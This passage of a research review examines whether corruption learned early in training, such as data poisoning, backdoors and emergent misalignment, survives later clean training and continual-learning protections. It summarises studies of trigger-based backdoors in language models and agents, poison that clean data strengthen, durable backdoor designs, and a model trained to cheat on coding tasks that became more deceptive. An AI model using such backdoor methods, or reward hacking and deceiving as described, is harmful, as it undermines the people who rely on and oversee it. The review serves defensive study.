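The model that had spent time at the higher setting did worse on all three tests (logic, format and false claims), although the last difference was not statistically significant. A second significance test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.0625 for logic. That is the lowest value possible with five pairs, so five seeds were too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests were also very small, with three questions on logic, four on format and two on false claims.

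A bigger problem is that the second version trained for 400 steps and the first for 200. Pollanen takes the extra training to make the worse result more striking, but too much preference training can damage a model's other abilities. The experiment did not include a version trained for 400 steps at 0.01, which would have distinguished the two explanations. The result therefore fits hysteresis but is weak evidence for it. The second stage was also short, so even if the damage was real, it might have faded with more training.

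### Forgetting the early data and still learning worse

Harwani and Zheng define a direct measure of how much a bad start costs in the long run. They compare two models with the same number of parameters, $N$. One starts on the target data, which is what the model is ultimately supposed to learn, and the other starts on something else. Both then go through the same second phase, made up mostly of target data. The measure, which they call primacy sensitivity, is the gap in loss on the target data that remains after very long training:

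$$\Delta(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[\,\ell(\theta_{\text{other}}(t)) - \ell(\theta_{\text{target}}(t))\,\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the target data and $t$ is the number of training steps. For image networks, Harwani and Zheng use the error rate as the loss. If later training erases the effect of the start, the gap is zero.

The gap almost vanished in the largest image network first trained on random labels, but not in any language model first trained on something other than English, even at a billion parameters. Harwani and Zheng attribute this difference to the amount of text, which they increased with model size so that the larger language models would still be short of capacity.

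The training lengths make this explanation doubtful. The billion-parameter model trained on about 1.4 billion bytes of text, while the stage of OLMo training that Banaei and colleagues repeated used 50 billion tokens for a model of similar size. The billion-parameter model also had less text for its size than the smallest model, with 1.4 bytes per parameter compared with nearly 3. Over such a short run, a slow recovery could easily look like no recovery. The language results show that a bad start can still matter after an equally long second phase, but not that the gap is permanent.

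In both sets of experiments, a quarter of the second-phase updates still came from the other kind of data. Both models in each pair received these updates, so the updates alone cannot explain the gap, but they may have kept it from closing. Harwani and Zheng included them in the language experiments to preserve some of what the models had learned early. In a test without them, some 100-million-parameter models forgot the first kind of data and fitted the new kind better. An operator whose data really are clean after the bad week may therefore see a smaller lasting effect than these experiments suggest.

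Forgetting bad data does not necessarily undo its effects, since the small image networks stayed less accurate even after they had largely stopped reproducing the random labels. To find out why, Harwani and Zheng compared the units that were most active on the random labels after the first phase with those most active on the target task after the second. Small networks reused many of the same units, but the overlap generally fell as networks got larger, and the larger ones mostly used different units. The accuracy gap also shrank with size, which fits the idea that large networks can learn the target task with other units, while small ones have to repurpose those shaped by bad data. However, this is a correlation, and when the researchers counted only the very most active units, the overlap rose again in the larger networks.

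A network might forget what it learned from false labels and still be worse at learning afterward. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. Suppose the bad week changes one such unit so that its input is negative for every ordinary message. The unit then outputs zero, so whatever it learned from the false labels no longer affects the filter. Its gradient is also zero, so ordinary mail can't bring it back into use unless changes elsewhere in the network make its input positive again. Until that happens, the filter has one fewer unit for learning to detect new kinds of fraud.

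A network can also forget its early data and still learn well. Constantinescu and colleagues' language models forgot their first language but learned English just as well despite starting it late. Whether a model has forgotten its early data is therefore a poor guide to whether those data still limit it. A better test is to train it on something new and compare its progress with that of a model that never received corrupted updates.

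## What the later data must contain

Clean data remove an error only if training on them changes the weights that cause it. The most optimistic view is that enough ordinary data will eventually do this. The alternative is that later data must include the cases the model gets wrong, along with the right answers.

Suppose a small charity emails its supporters once a year. Its appeal goes out during the spam filter's second week, when a faulty rule labels every copy as spam. For the next eleven months, the filter trains on thousands of correctly labelled messages a day, none of them from the charity.

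### Diluting and contradicting an error

The ordinary mail dilutes the error, because false labels become a smaller share of everything the filter has trained on. A correctly labelled appeal from the charity would contradict it. To compare the two, let $f(x)$ be the score that the filter gives message $x$ before converting it into a probability $p$ of spam. One training step on message $x$ with label $y$ changes the score of a different message $x'$ by about

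$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,(p - y)\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two messages, which measures how much their scores depend on the same weights. In the word-weight filter, this is the number of words they share, counting the sender's address as a word.

Suppose the appeal has 20 words, including the address, and the filter gives it a spam probability of 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on one more copy with the correct label lowers the appeal's score by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 20 = 1.8$, which reduces its spam probability from 0.9 to about 0.6. An ordinary legitimate message that shares five words with the appeal, and that the filter already gives a spam probability of 0.01, lowers the appeal's score by only 0.005. It would take 360 such messages to match one corrected appeal. Ordinary spam that shares the same words raises the score,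 so much of this effect cancels out.

Ordinary mail can still correct the weights of common words such as "donate", but the weight of the charity's address does not change, just as the weight of "KX-41" did not.

Two inputs to a neural network usually overlap at least slightly, which may be how harmless instructions weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. But fixing the error isn't part of the training objective on unrelated data, so training on that data can correct the error only weakly or even make it worse.

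### When the share of clean data matters

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining language models (500 million to 7 billion parameters) on contradictory statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. Some statements gave the correct answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the planted wrong answer to 5–9% of questions. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was over 55%. In each case, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. This is close to what the loss implies. If a share $\rho$ of the statements ends in the wrong answer, a model minimises its loss by giving that answer probability $\rho$, so it should usually prefer the more common version.

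This experiment presented true and false statements together, so it measures the effect of their balance, not recovery from an earlier mistake. It does show how much the proportion of false statements matters when the true ones address the same questions. But in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the clean text was unrelated to the trigger, and a fixed number of poisoned documents worked regardless of the amount of clean text.

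Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) derive a similar distinction mathematically in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. In their simplified model, every example contains exactly one feature, and each feature's weight depends only on the examples that contain it. A spam filter that judged mail only by the sender's address would work this way.

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned. If each feature has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can move that feature's weight far from its correct value. Most features get no poisoned examples, and the number that do is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the average damage is too. If each feature has many clean examples, every weight is off by a small amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The damage depends on the square of that amount, so it is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore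 halves the damage in the first case and quarters it in the second, provided the limit on any one example's influence stays the same.

If a mail filter has one false label and two correct ones for a sender, a third of its evidence about that sender is wrong. With 999 correct labels, that share falls to 0.1%. A filter trained on millions of messages can still have very few from a particular sender, so the total amount of clean mail is a poor guide to whether a particular error will fade.

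Halder and colleagues also consider what happens when a language model continues training from weights that poison has already damaged. They approximate the loss near those weights as a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. If $\lambda$ is the steepness in one direction, the displacement left in that direction after training for a time $T$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda T}$. Steep directions recover quickly and flat ones slowly. If there are enough nearly flat directions, the total damage carried over shrinks roughly as

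$$T^{-\beta}$$

for some positive $\beta$, instead of exponentially as in the one-weight learner. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, it takes four times as much training to halve the damage and sixteen times as much to halve it again. Any poison that continues to arrive has a separate effect, which grows with time.

This prediction supports the first view, but only for the model's general quality. In the theory, damage means how much worse the model predicts clean text. A direction can be flat because the model doesn't need it to predict clean text, as with the weight for "KX-41". The measured damage could therefore fall to almost nothing while a backdoor remained. The prediction also depends on the model having many nearly flat directions, an assumption that Halder and colleagues checked in a model with 168 million parameters.

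### Realignment with a few good examples

Good data from an unrelated subject can contradict an error if the error also affects the model's answers on that subject. Emergent misalignment is one such error because it spreads from insecure code to other subjects.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied how easily good data reverse such misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, then continued training one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice.

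After 35 steps of four examples each, or about 140 examples, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% (a single ambiguous answer) for the copy trained on secure code and 0.5% for the one trained on health advice. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Restoring aligned answers took far fewer good examples than the researchers had used to make the model misaligned.

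The gradient formula may explain why so few were enough. A misaligned model is likely to give bad health advice, so its error on the correct answers is large. Correcting that error also changes weights that affect its answers to other questions. The spam filter gets no such correction for the charity, because its predictions on other people's mail are already right.

The copy trained on secure code recovered more thoroughly, however, and by the end of retraining it was less likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain reverse more of the bad fine-tuning, while data from another domain mainly stop its effects from spreading to other subjects. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to the baseline after 180 steps. The baseline was a model trained on secure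 code from the start, which is close to a clean-history model.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find features that became more active after the bad training. One of them, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better, so the feature helps cause the misbehaviour.

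Training on health advice lowered this feature's activity but did not return it to its starting level, which gives some support to the third view. The remaining activity might be harmless, but two other results in the same study are reasons for caution. When only 5% of a fine-tuning dataset was bad, the feature was already more active, although the main test showed no misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model showed no misalignment on the main test either, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

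The main test used ordinary questions, so it would also have missed the kind of misbehaviour Dubiński and colleagues found, which appears only when prompts resemble the bad training data. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment and do not expect light fine-tuning to fix every kind.

In one of their experiments, harmless data made an existing problem worse. They started with a version of GPT-4o trained without safety data, which gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, nearly all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written text and code raised that rate by up to a factor of three, mostly in the same areas. When they fine-tuned it on correct answers written by a model instead, the rate stayed about the same or fell. They did not establish the cause, but the result suggests that harmless data will not necessarily correct a model.

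### Clean data that strengthen a poison

Clean data can even make a poison work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They instructed one copy of the model to answer only in German, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy on the lists. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up another model's habits from such data if the two started from the same weights. Every prompt in the poisoned data came from a user called Michael.

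A model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, written for users with other names or no name and without the German instruction. A model trained on this mix answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0% German answers, so longer training does not explain the difference.

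A small image classifier showed a similar effect. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and falsely labelled as 7, along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, it classified 60.5% of them as 7.

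Without the clean digits, the classifier also labeled 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. With them, this error disappeared, but the patch had a stronger effect on digits that had never been poisoned. An operator who tested only unpatched images would have seen a large improvement.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could account for the unwanted behaviour. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and the task is a much stronger signal than the trigger, a name in the prompt, so the model mostly links the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the behaviour, rule out that link and leave the trigger as the only explanation for the poisoned examples.

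Suppose, for example, that the word-weight spam filter receives loan offers containing nine ordinary words and the code "KX-41", and false reports push the total score of these messages down by 2. The ten weights share the change equally, so the code's weight falls by only 0.2. If correctly labelled loan offers without the code are mixed in, they keep pushing the nine ordinary weights back up. The false reports can then lower the score only through the code, whose weight ends up 2 below its starting value. An invoice scam that carries the code now has its score lowered by 2 instead of 0.2.

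The type of clean data mattered. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. In the digit experiment, adding 9,000 more correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9, instead of clean digits from 0 to 4, lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%. The clean data that strengthened the poison closely resembled it but lacked the trigger, so they contradicted the error everywhere except where the trigger was present.

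Very heavy dilution with clean data also weakened the effect. With only 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates of German answers were 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. At 200,000, there was on average about one poisoned example for every three training batches.

All of these results come from models trained on mixtures of poisoned and clean data. Clarke and colleagues also trained models on each kind alone, but never on poisoned data first and clean data afterwards. Their findings therefore do not settle what happens when a week of poisoned mail is followed by years of clean mail.

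In the simple filter, the order of the data matters. If the false reports stop before the clean loan offers arrive, the nine ordinary weights recover, but no later message contains the code, so the code's weight stays 0.2 below its starting value. The clean data therefore neither strengthen the backdoor nor remove it. A neural network could behave differently, because clean training also changes the weights that respond to the code. Only a sequential experiment would show whether those changes strengthen or weaken the backdoor.

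The mixture result may still apply within the bad week. If only some of that week's labels were false, the filter trained on poisoned and clean messages together. Correctly labelled loan offers could then have helped it link the false labels to the code before the long clean period began.

### Poison that survives ordinary post-training

Post-training a language model is a natural test of whether clean data can remove an error it wasn't chosen to fix. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that the effects of poison in a chatbot's pretraining data could survive both fine-tuning and preference training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, extended this to agents, which act on a computer instead of only producing text. The poison was meant to make the agent run a harmful command when a trigger appeared.

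How much survived depended heavily on the trigger. One kind of trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, and another was a rare string of characters not found in normal text. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command after all three stages of clean post-training.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
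|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. For the largest model, the reported 92.7% could come from an average success rate of about 8% per attempt, and the 10.5% from about 0.35%. These are the lowest averages that could produce those figures, and the true averages are higher if some prompts worked much better than others. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command.

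Later stages of post-training did little to remove either version of the backdoor, whereas instruction tuning had removed most of the bias introduced by planted public comments. For the rare string, the largest model's rate was 13.1% after fine-tuning, 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. The training data included conversations chosen for safety, which covered good conduct in general, and command-line tasks, the kind of work in which the backdoor operated. Training on secure code had been enough to realign GPT-4o because that model misbehaved without a trigger. Here, the backdoor changed behaviour only when its trigger was present, so correct commands in ordinary tasks did not counteract it.

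The first clean stage, fine-tuning on conversations, raised the backdoor's success rate because it taught the models the chat format. Right after pretraining, before they had learned that format, they rarely produced the harmful command in a chat.

The researchers suggest that the poison had given the model a false belief about which action a situation calls for. Clean post-training could then improve the model's use of tools without correcting that belief. Poison that taught a pattern of response was much weaker, with a final rate of 3.2% for the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger. Clean conversations may have overwritten the pattern, since they contain many competing responses. But the experiment cannot confirm this, because rates were already low before fine-tuning, which makes it hard to tell whether clean data removed the backdoor or it never formed properly.

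Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. A developer who relied on these scores would have had no reason to look for examples that contradicted the backdoor, and could hardly have written them without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

A continual learner might still see some contradicting examples by chance. The ordinary-text trigger can occur in normal use, so an agent that trains on its users' corrections would sometimes see it with the right command, but would almost never see a rare string. The ordinary-text trigger survived post-training best, yet it may be the easier one to correct with ordinary data, provided that users notice the harmful command and their corrections reach the training data.

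## Whether protecting old knowledge also protects the corruption

Continual-learning methods limit how far new data can change a model, to prevent catastrophic forgetting. But forgetting is also how a model would lose corruption on its own, and these limits reduce the effect of later data that contradict an error. The main methods penalise changes to important weights, keep the model's outputs close to its old ones, or replay old examples. All of them preserve earlier learning, so they may protect an error the spam filter learned in its second week as much as what it learned correctly in its first.

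### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When a network finishes task A, the training program saves the value $s_j$ of each weight $j$ and uses A's data to calculate that weight's Fisher information, $F_j$. It then trains on task B with the loss

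$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - s_j)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on task B, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The second term pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. The program needs none of A's data at this stage.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, rearranging the pixels in a different way for each task. With ordinary training, the network quickly got worse at the earlier tasks. Pulling every weight toward its old value with equal strength reduced this loss, but the network could not learn the new tasks properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks while retaining more of the earlier ones than it did with ordinary training.

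If task A was corrupt, the penalty pulls the weights towards their corrupted values. The one-weight learner had an error of 0.65 when the clean data began. Its loss has a second derivative of 1, so $F = 1$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the total loss on clean data is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 0.65)^2$. The minimum is at 0.325, so clean training removes only half the error, however long it continues.

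More clean tasks may not help. If the program adds a new spring after each task, the third task has springs anchored at 0.65 and 0.325, while the data pull towards 0. The average of those three values is again 0.325, and it stays at 0.325 for every later task.

EWC can also protect a hidden backdoor. The bad week's mail contained the code "KX-41", so the Fisher calculation counts the code's weight as important. This makes no difference in the word-weight filter, because ordinary mail never moves that weight. In a neural network, however, EWC's penalty resists the incidental weight changes that might otherwise erase the backdoor.

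### Matching the old model's outputs

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016) introduced a method, LwF, that constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. Before each new task, the training program saves a copy of the network and records the copy's outputs on the new task's examples. It then trains the network to both predict the new labels and reproduce the recorded outputs. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) compares the saved copy to a teacher and the network in training to a student.

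Suppose the bad week taught the spam filter to give invoices a spam probability of 0.9, and the provider then adopts LwF. Each new invoice has two targets, the correct label of 0 and the recorded output of 0.9. If both count equally, the loss is lowest at their average, 0.45. When the provider saves a new copy, its output is 0.45, so the next round of training lowers the probability to about 0.22. The error halves with each new copy, whereas it stayed at 0.325 under EWC.

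This works only because new labels and old outputs concern the same question. In the original method, each task has its own set of outputs, so the labels for a new task don't correct mistakes on an old one, and the student copies those mistakes.

LwF should protect a backdoor less than it protects a visible error. None of the new mail contains "KX-41", so the recorded outputs don't include the old filter's responses to the code. LwF can preserve the backdoor only indirectly, by limiting how much the whole network changes.

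### Replaying old examples

Replay keeps old data in the training mix, so its effect depends on which data the program stored. Suppose a tenth of the stored examples are corrupt and half of all updates come from storage. Corrupt examples then make up 5% of updates. In the one-weight learner, the update is still

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,y$$

but the label $y$ now averages 0.05 instead of 0, and so the weight settles at 0.05 on average. If exactly every twentieth update uses a corrupt example, the weight jumps to about 0.11 each time and sinks to about 0.015 before the next one. It never reaches 0, however long training continues. Without replay, the error would have been below 0.01 after 40 clean steps.

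How much of the stored mail comes from a bad week therefore depends on how the program fills its storage. If it keeps a random sample of all the mail so far, one bad week makes up about 1% of the sample after two years, and that share keeps shrinking. If it fills the storage in the first two weeks and never replaces anything, half of the stored mail will always be from the bad week.

Clean stored examples speed up recovery. If the program replays one for every new message, the error shrinks by 19% per new message instead of 10%, so it halves about every three messages instead of every seven. Part of this gain comes from the extra training. Replay helps more when the stored examples cover cases missing from the new data. The program would otherwise go eleven months without a correction for the charity that writes once a year, but replaying one correctly labeled appeal could provide a correction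 every day.

Some systems replay generated examples because they cannot keep the originals. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A second network learns to produce examples that resemble the earlier tasks, the old model labels them, and the new model trains on these and the new data. With $T$ tasks, the new data get a weight of $1/T$ in the loss, so with five tasks the old model's labels, right or wrong, count four times as much as the new ones.

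Umer and Polikar studied an attacker who tries to ruin a model's performance on one task by poisoning the data of later tasks. Replaying clean examples of the targeted task gave the model a "built-in, natural defense", because each round of replay countered the false association from the poisoned data. An attacker who knew about the replay could get around it by hiding poisoned examples of the targeted task among the later data, and poisoning 1% of the training data was enough.

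### Do backdoors outlast protected training?

Guo and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers during the first of several tasks, then trained the classifiers on clean data for the rest. In a ResNet-18 network that used LwF on five CIFAR-10 tasks, three ordinary backdoors, including BadNets, all failed after two or three more tasks. With generated replay, one failed at the second task, one at the third and one at the fourth. So protection against forgetting does not automatically protect a backdoor, at least under these two methods. The comparison did not include EWC, which should protect a backdoor more directly.

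The researchers also designed backdoors to last. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, of one of these backdoors in ResNet-18. The data are again handwritten digits with rearranged pixels, this time in ten tasks.

| Method | How it protects old tasks | CIFAR-10 | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 90 | 89 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Penalises changes to important weights | 90 | 93 |
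| Context-dependent gating | Uses different units for each task | 82 | 92 |
| LwF | Matches old outputs | 90 | 93 |
| Deep generative replay | Replays generated examples | 89 | 91 |
| A-GEM | Replays stored examples | 93 | 85 |

The backdoor survived under every method. In a small test network, the weights changed much less under EWC than under A-GEM (an average of 3.93 versus 9.52 on the researchers' scale), but neither method consistently had the higher backdoor success rate. Guo and colleagues adjusted the attack to suit each kind of method, so similar success rates do not mean that the methods protect backdoors equally well. In a text classifier, the backdoor weakened somewhat, with its success rate falling to 85% by the tenth task.

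These attacks also need more access than most attackers have. One requires control over how the model trains on a whole task, and the other requires tampering with the training code. An attack by spammers who can only send false reports is closer to the ordinary attacks that failed.

Guo and colleagues' backdoor may also depend on an easy setting. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* argues that the leading earlier attack relies on certain important units staying stable, and that they do not when a model has to choose among all the classes it has learned. Earlier backdoors faded considerably in that setting, but a new one designed for it lasted.

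### The persistence paradox

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in graph data. Its networks learned to classify items by their links to other items, such as citations between research papers. The attacker corrupted only the first task, and 19 to 34 clean tasks followed.

The researchers tested each backdoor in two settings. In the easier one, the network was given each item's task and chose between only two classes. Eight ordinary graph backdoors ended with success rates of 47–69% in this setting, which may be little better than chance. In the harder setting, the network chose among all the classes seen so far, and the same backdoors ended at 3–7%. The lasting backdoor from Guo and colleagues, adapted to graphs, ended at 78–85% in the easier setting but only 3–6% in the harder one. Li and colleagues' own backdoor ended at 95–99.9% in both, and the networks' accuracy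 on clean data stayed close to normal in most cases.

Li and colleagues call their explanation the persistence paradox. Their backdoor depends on much the same weight changes as the correct knowledge from the first task, so later training that preserves the knowledge also preserves the backdoor. The ordinary backdoors lacked this overlap, so the networks could lose them and still remember the task. On this account, corruption survives when the protection method cannot separate it from something useful.

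Repeating the first task strengthened the connection. In a sequence of 20 tasks, the researchers replaced the fifth, tenth or fifteenth task with the first. The attack success rate rose each time, although the attacker did nothing further. An operator who retrains a model on old material to keep it from forgetting might also strengthen the corruption.

The attacker in the experiment had full access to the network and controlled its training on the first task. All of the networks also used some protection against forgetting, so the results do not show how long the same backdoor would have lasted without it. Pham and colleagues provide some evidence on this point, since they built durable backdoors using continual learning techniques to counter forgetting.

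Even without an attacker, an error can be tied to correct knowledge. If some of the invoices that the faulty rule marked as spam were fraudulent, the filter may also have learned to detect fake invoices. The weights it uses to detect them would then also make it block real ones, and a penalty that protects the correct behavior would also protect the error.

### Removing a backdoor by forgetting it

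If forgetting removes corruption, a developer could try to cause forgetting deliberately. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat backdoor removal as the third task in a sequence, after the clean task and the backdoor. They define removal as complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model with a clean training history, on both clean and triggered inputs.

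A network forgets a task most when later training moves the weights in directions the task depends on. Zhu and colleagues conclude that repair training should move the weights directly against the change the backdoor made, and at right angles to the changes the clean task needs. Training on ordinary clean data seldom does this, because it mostly moves the weights in directions that matter for clean inputs.

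Their method, BI-BAU, looks for small changes to clean images that set off the backdoor, then trains the model to classify the altered images correctly. They tested it on ResNet-18 with ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 and compared it with earlier methods. After each repair, they briefly trained the model on data that included a few poisoned examples, the same test that Min and colleagues used. The table gives averages in percent. The last row shows an idealised repair that uses real examples of the backdoor.

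| Repair | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success after repair | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 97.0 | – |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9 | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| RNP | 84.6 | 27.2 | 53.0 |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 |
| BI-BAU | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Idealised | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

Removed backdoors came back under the earlier methods. SAU had the lowest success rate of the five after repair but the highest after retraining, so a low rate after repair did not guarantee a low rate after retraining. BI-BAU came close to the idealised repair on average, but one kind of backdoor returned to a 33.8% success rate after BI-BAU, and another returned to 70.8% even after the idealised repair.

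The repair also lowered accuracy on clean images by about six percentage points. Zhu and colleagues expect some loss whenever a backdoor uses the same features as the clean task, because counteracting the backdoor then disturbs the clean task too. For the developer, the persistence paradox means that removing corruption destroys more useful knowledge when the two are more closely tied.

### Forgetting only what is wrong

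A method that cannot distinguish correct lessons from errors will preserve both from the first two weeks if its protection is strong, and let both fade if it is weak. Changing $\lambda$ or the amount of replay only shifts the balance between retaining and forgetting, as Pawlak and colleagues found when a stronger LwF penalty reduced the damage to later tasks but increased it on earlier ones.

Even a model that loses both the old knowledge and the corruption may not lose them completely. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites evidence that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can bring back abilities a network seemed to have lost.

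Some newer methods forget selectively, but they may still protect corruption. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the directions of gradients and then accepts, adjusts or discards each update. This controls how much the network forgets, but a gradient's direction doesn't show whether the update is correct. An update that corrects an old error conflicts with what the network learned before, just as a harmful update does, so the method could block either.

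*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) finds that a moderate amount of forgetting makes neural networks learn more efficiently, even when the data do not change over time. What the network forgets depends on what helps it learn from current data. It would probably forget a visible error, which raises the loss, but a backdoor whose trigger never appears in current data does not raise the loss and so may remain.

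Someone can also decide directly which knowledge is out of date. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) proposes that AI agents in companies should sort old knowledge into what should influence them now, what should lie dormant and what they should retire. A company knows when it has replaced a rule or redesigned a system, so it can supply that information, but it would not know about a backdoor. The proposal is a set of design hypotheses that have not yet been shown to work.

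The best results come from a method that screens the data before training. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) add a small new module to a pretrained image network for each task and freeze the module afterwards. Freezing completely prevents forgetting, but it also stops later training from correcting any corruption in the module. The researchers therefore sort each class of images into two clusters before training and treat the tighter cluster as suspicious, because images with the same trigger tend to resemble each other. They correct the labels of some of the suspicious images and return those images to the training data.

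An attacker poisoned 5% of the images in every task. On CIFAR-100, the filtering and relabelling cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 27.5% to 0.08% and slightly raised accuracy on clean images, from 89.9% to 91.2%. With both in place, the success rate never exceeded 1.2% across three datasets and three kinds of attack. In the same BadNets test on CIFAR-100, the attack's success rate against five replay methods without a filter ranged from under 1% to 45%. The three methods with the highest attack success also had the lowest accuracy, at 31–33%, so some of their apparent backdoor responses may have been ordinary mistakes.

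Such a filter can avoid the dilemma only when corruption looks different from good data. Lin and colleagues assume that poisoned images form a separate group, but Zhu and colleagues cite attacks designed to break that assumption. Clustering might work against the faulty invoice rule, since the mislabelled invoices would form a tight group within the spam class. But thousands of nearly identical messages from a new fraud campaign would also form a tight group, and the filter might then discard the examples the model most needs.

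Another way to separate good memories from bad is to protect only knowledge that someone has checked. BI-BAU does this during its repair, using a version of the EWC penalty with the Fisher information calculated on trusted clean images. The penalty holds the weights that matter for those images and leaves the others freer to change. A continual learner could do the same from the start, using a small set of verified mail. The weight for "KX-41" would then be unprotected, but training on ordinary mail would still have to change it. Any good knowledge missing from the verified set would also be unprotected.

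## When the model's own outputs shape its next training data

The charity's yearly appeal can correct the spam filter only if someone labels the appeal "not spam". If the filter sends it to the spam folder and nobody looks there, it never gets that label. The arguments for recovery assume that later data do not depend on the model's mistakes, but here the mistake prevents the model from getting the data that would correct it.

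The problem affects only some errors. Users see and report spam that the filter lets through, but they mostly don't know when it blocks good mail.

Lenders and employers face the same difficulty, known as the selective labels problem. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, a lender observes repayment only if it makes the loan, and an employer observes job performance only if it hires the candidate. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 20%, and one group's true risk is 5%. If early bad data put the estimate for that group at 2%, the lender makes the loans, sees more defaults than expected and raises the estimate. If bad data put it at 40%, the lender refuses the whole group and so sees no repayments that would directly contradict the estimate, though loans to other people might still shift it through shared weights.

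### Ten false records in an urn

A model may also get some feedback on everything, but more on the areas it already focuses on. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this case with an urn model, in which the balls stand for past records.

In the simplest version, an inspector visits one of two districts each day, A or B. The chance of choosing A equals A's share of all past records, and each visit adds one record for the district visited. If A has $a$ records and B has $b$, A's expected share after the next visit is

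$$\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a+1}{a+b+1} + \frac{b}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b+1} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

This is the share A already had, so the expected share never moves.

Suppose each district starts with one record and someone then enters ten false ones for district A. A's expected share rises from 1/2 to 11/12, or about 92%, and stays there no matter how many true records follow. If the ten false records arrive instead when each district already has 500, A's expected share becomes 510/1010, or 50.5%. The same corruption moves the expected share by 42 percentage points in the first case and by half a point in the second. The urn has no plasticity to lose and no critical learning period, so early corruption matters more here because it affects where the later data come from.

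An inspector who chose districts by tossing a coin would recover. After 1,000 visits, A's expected share would be 511/1012, again about 50.5%, and it would keep approaching one half.

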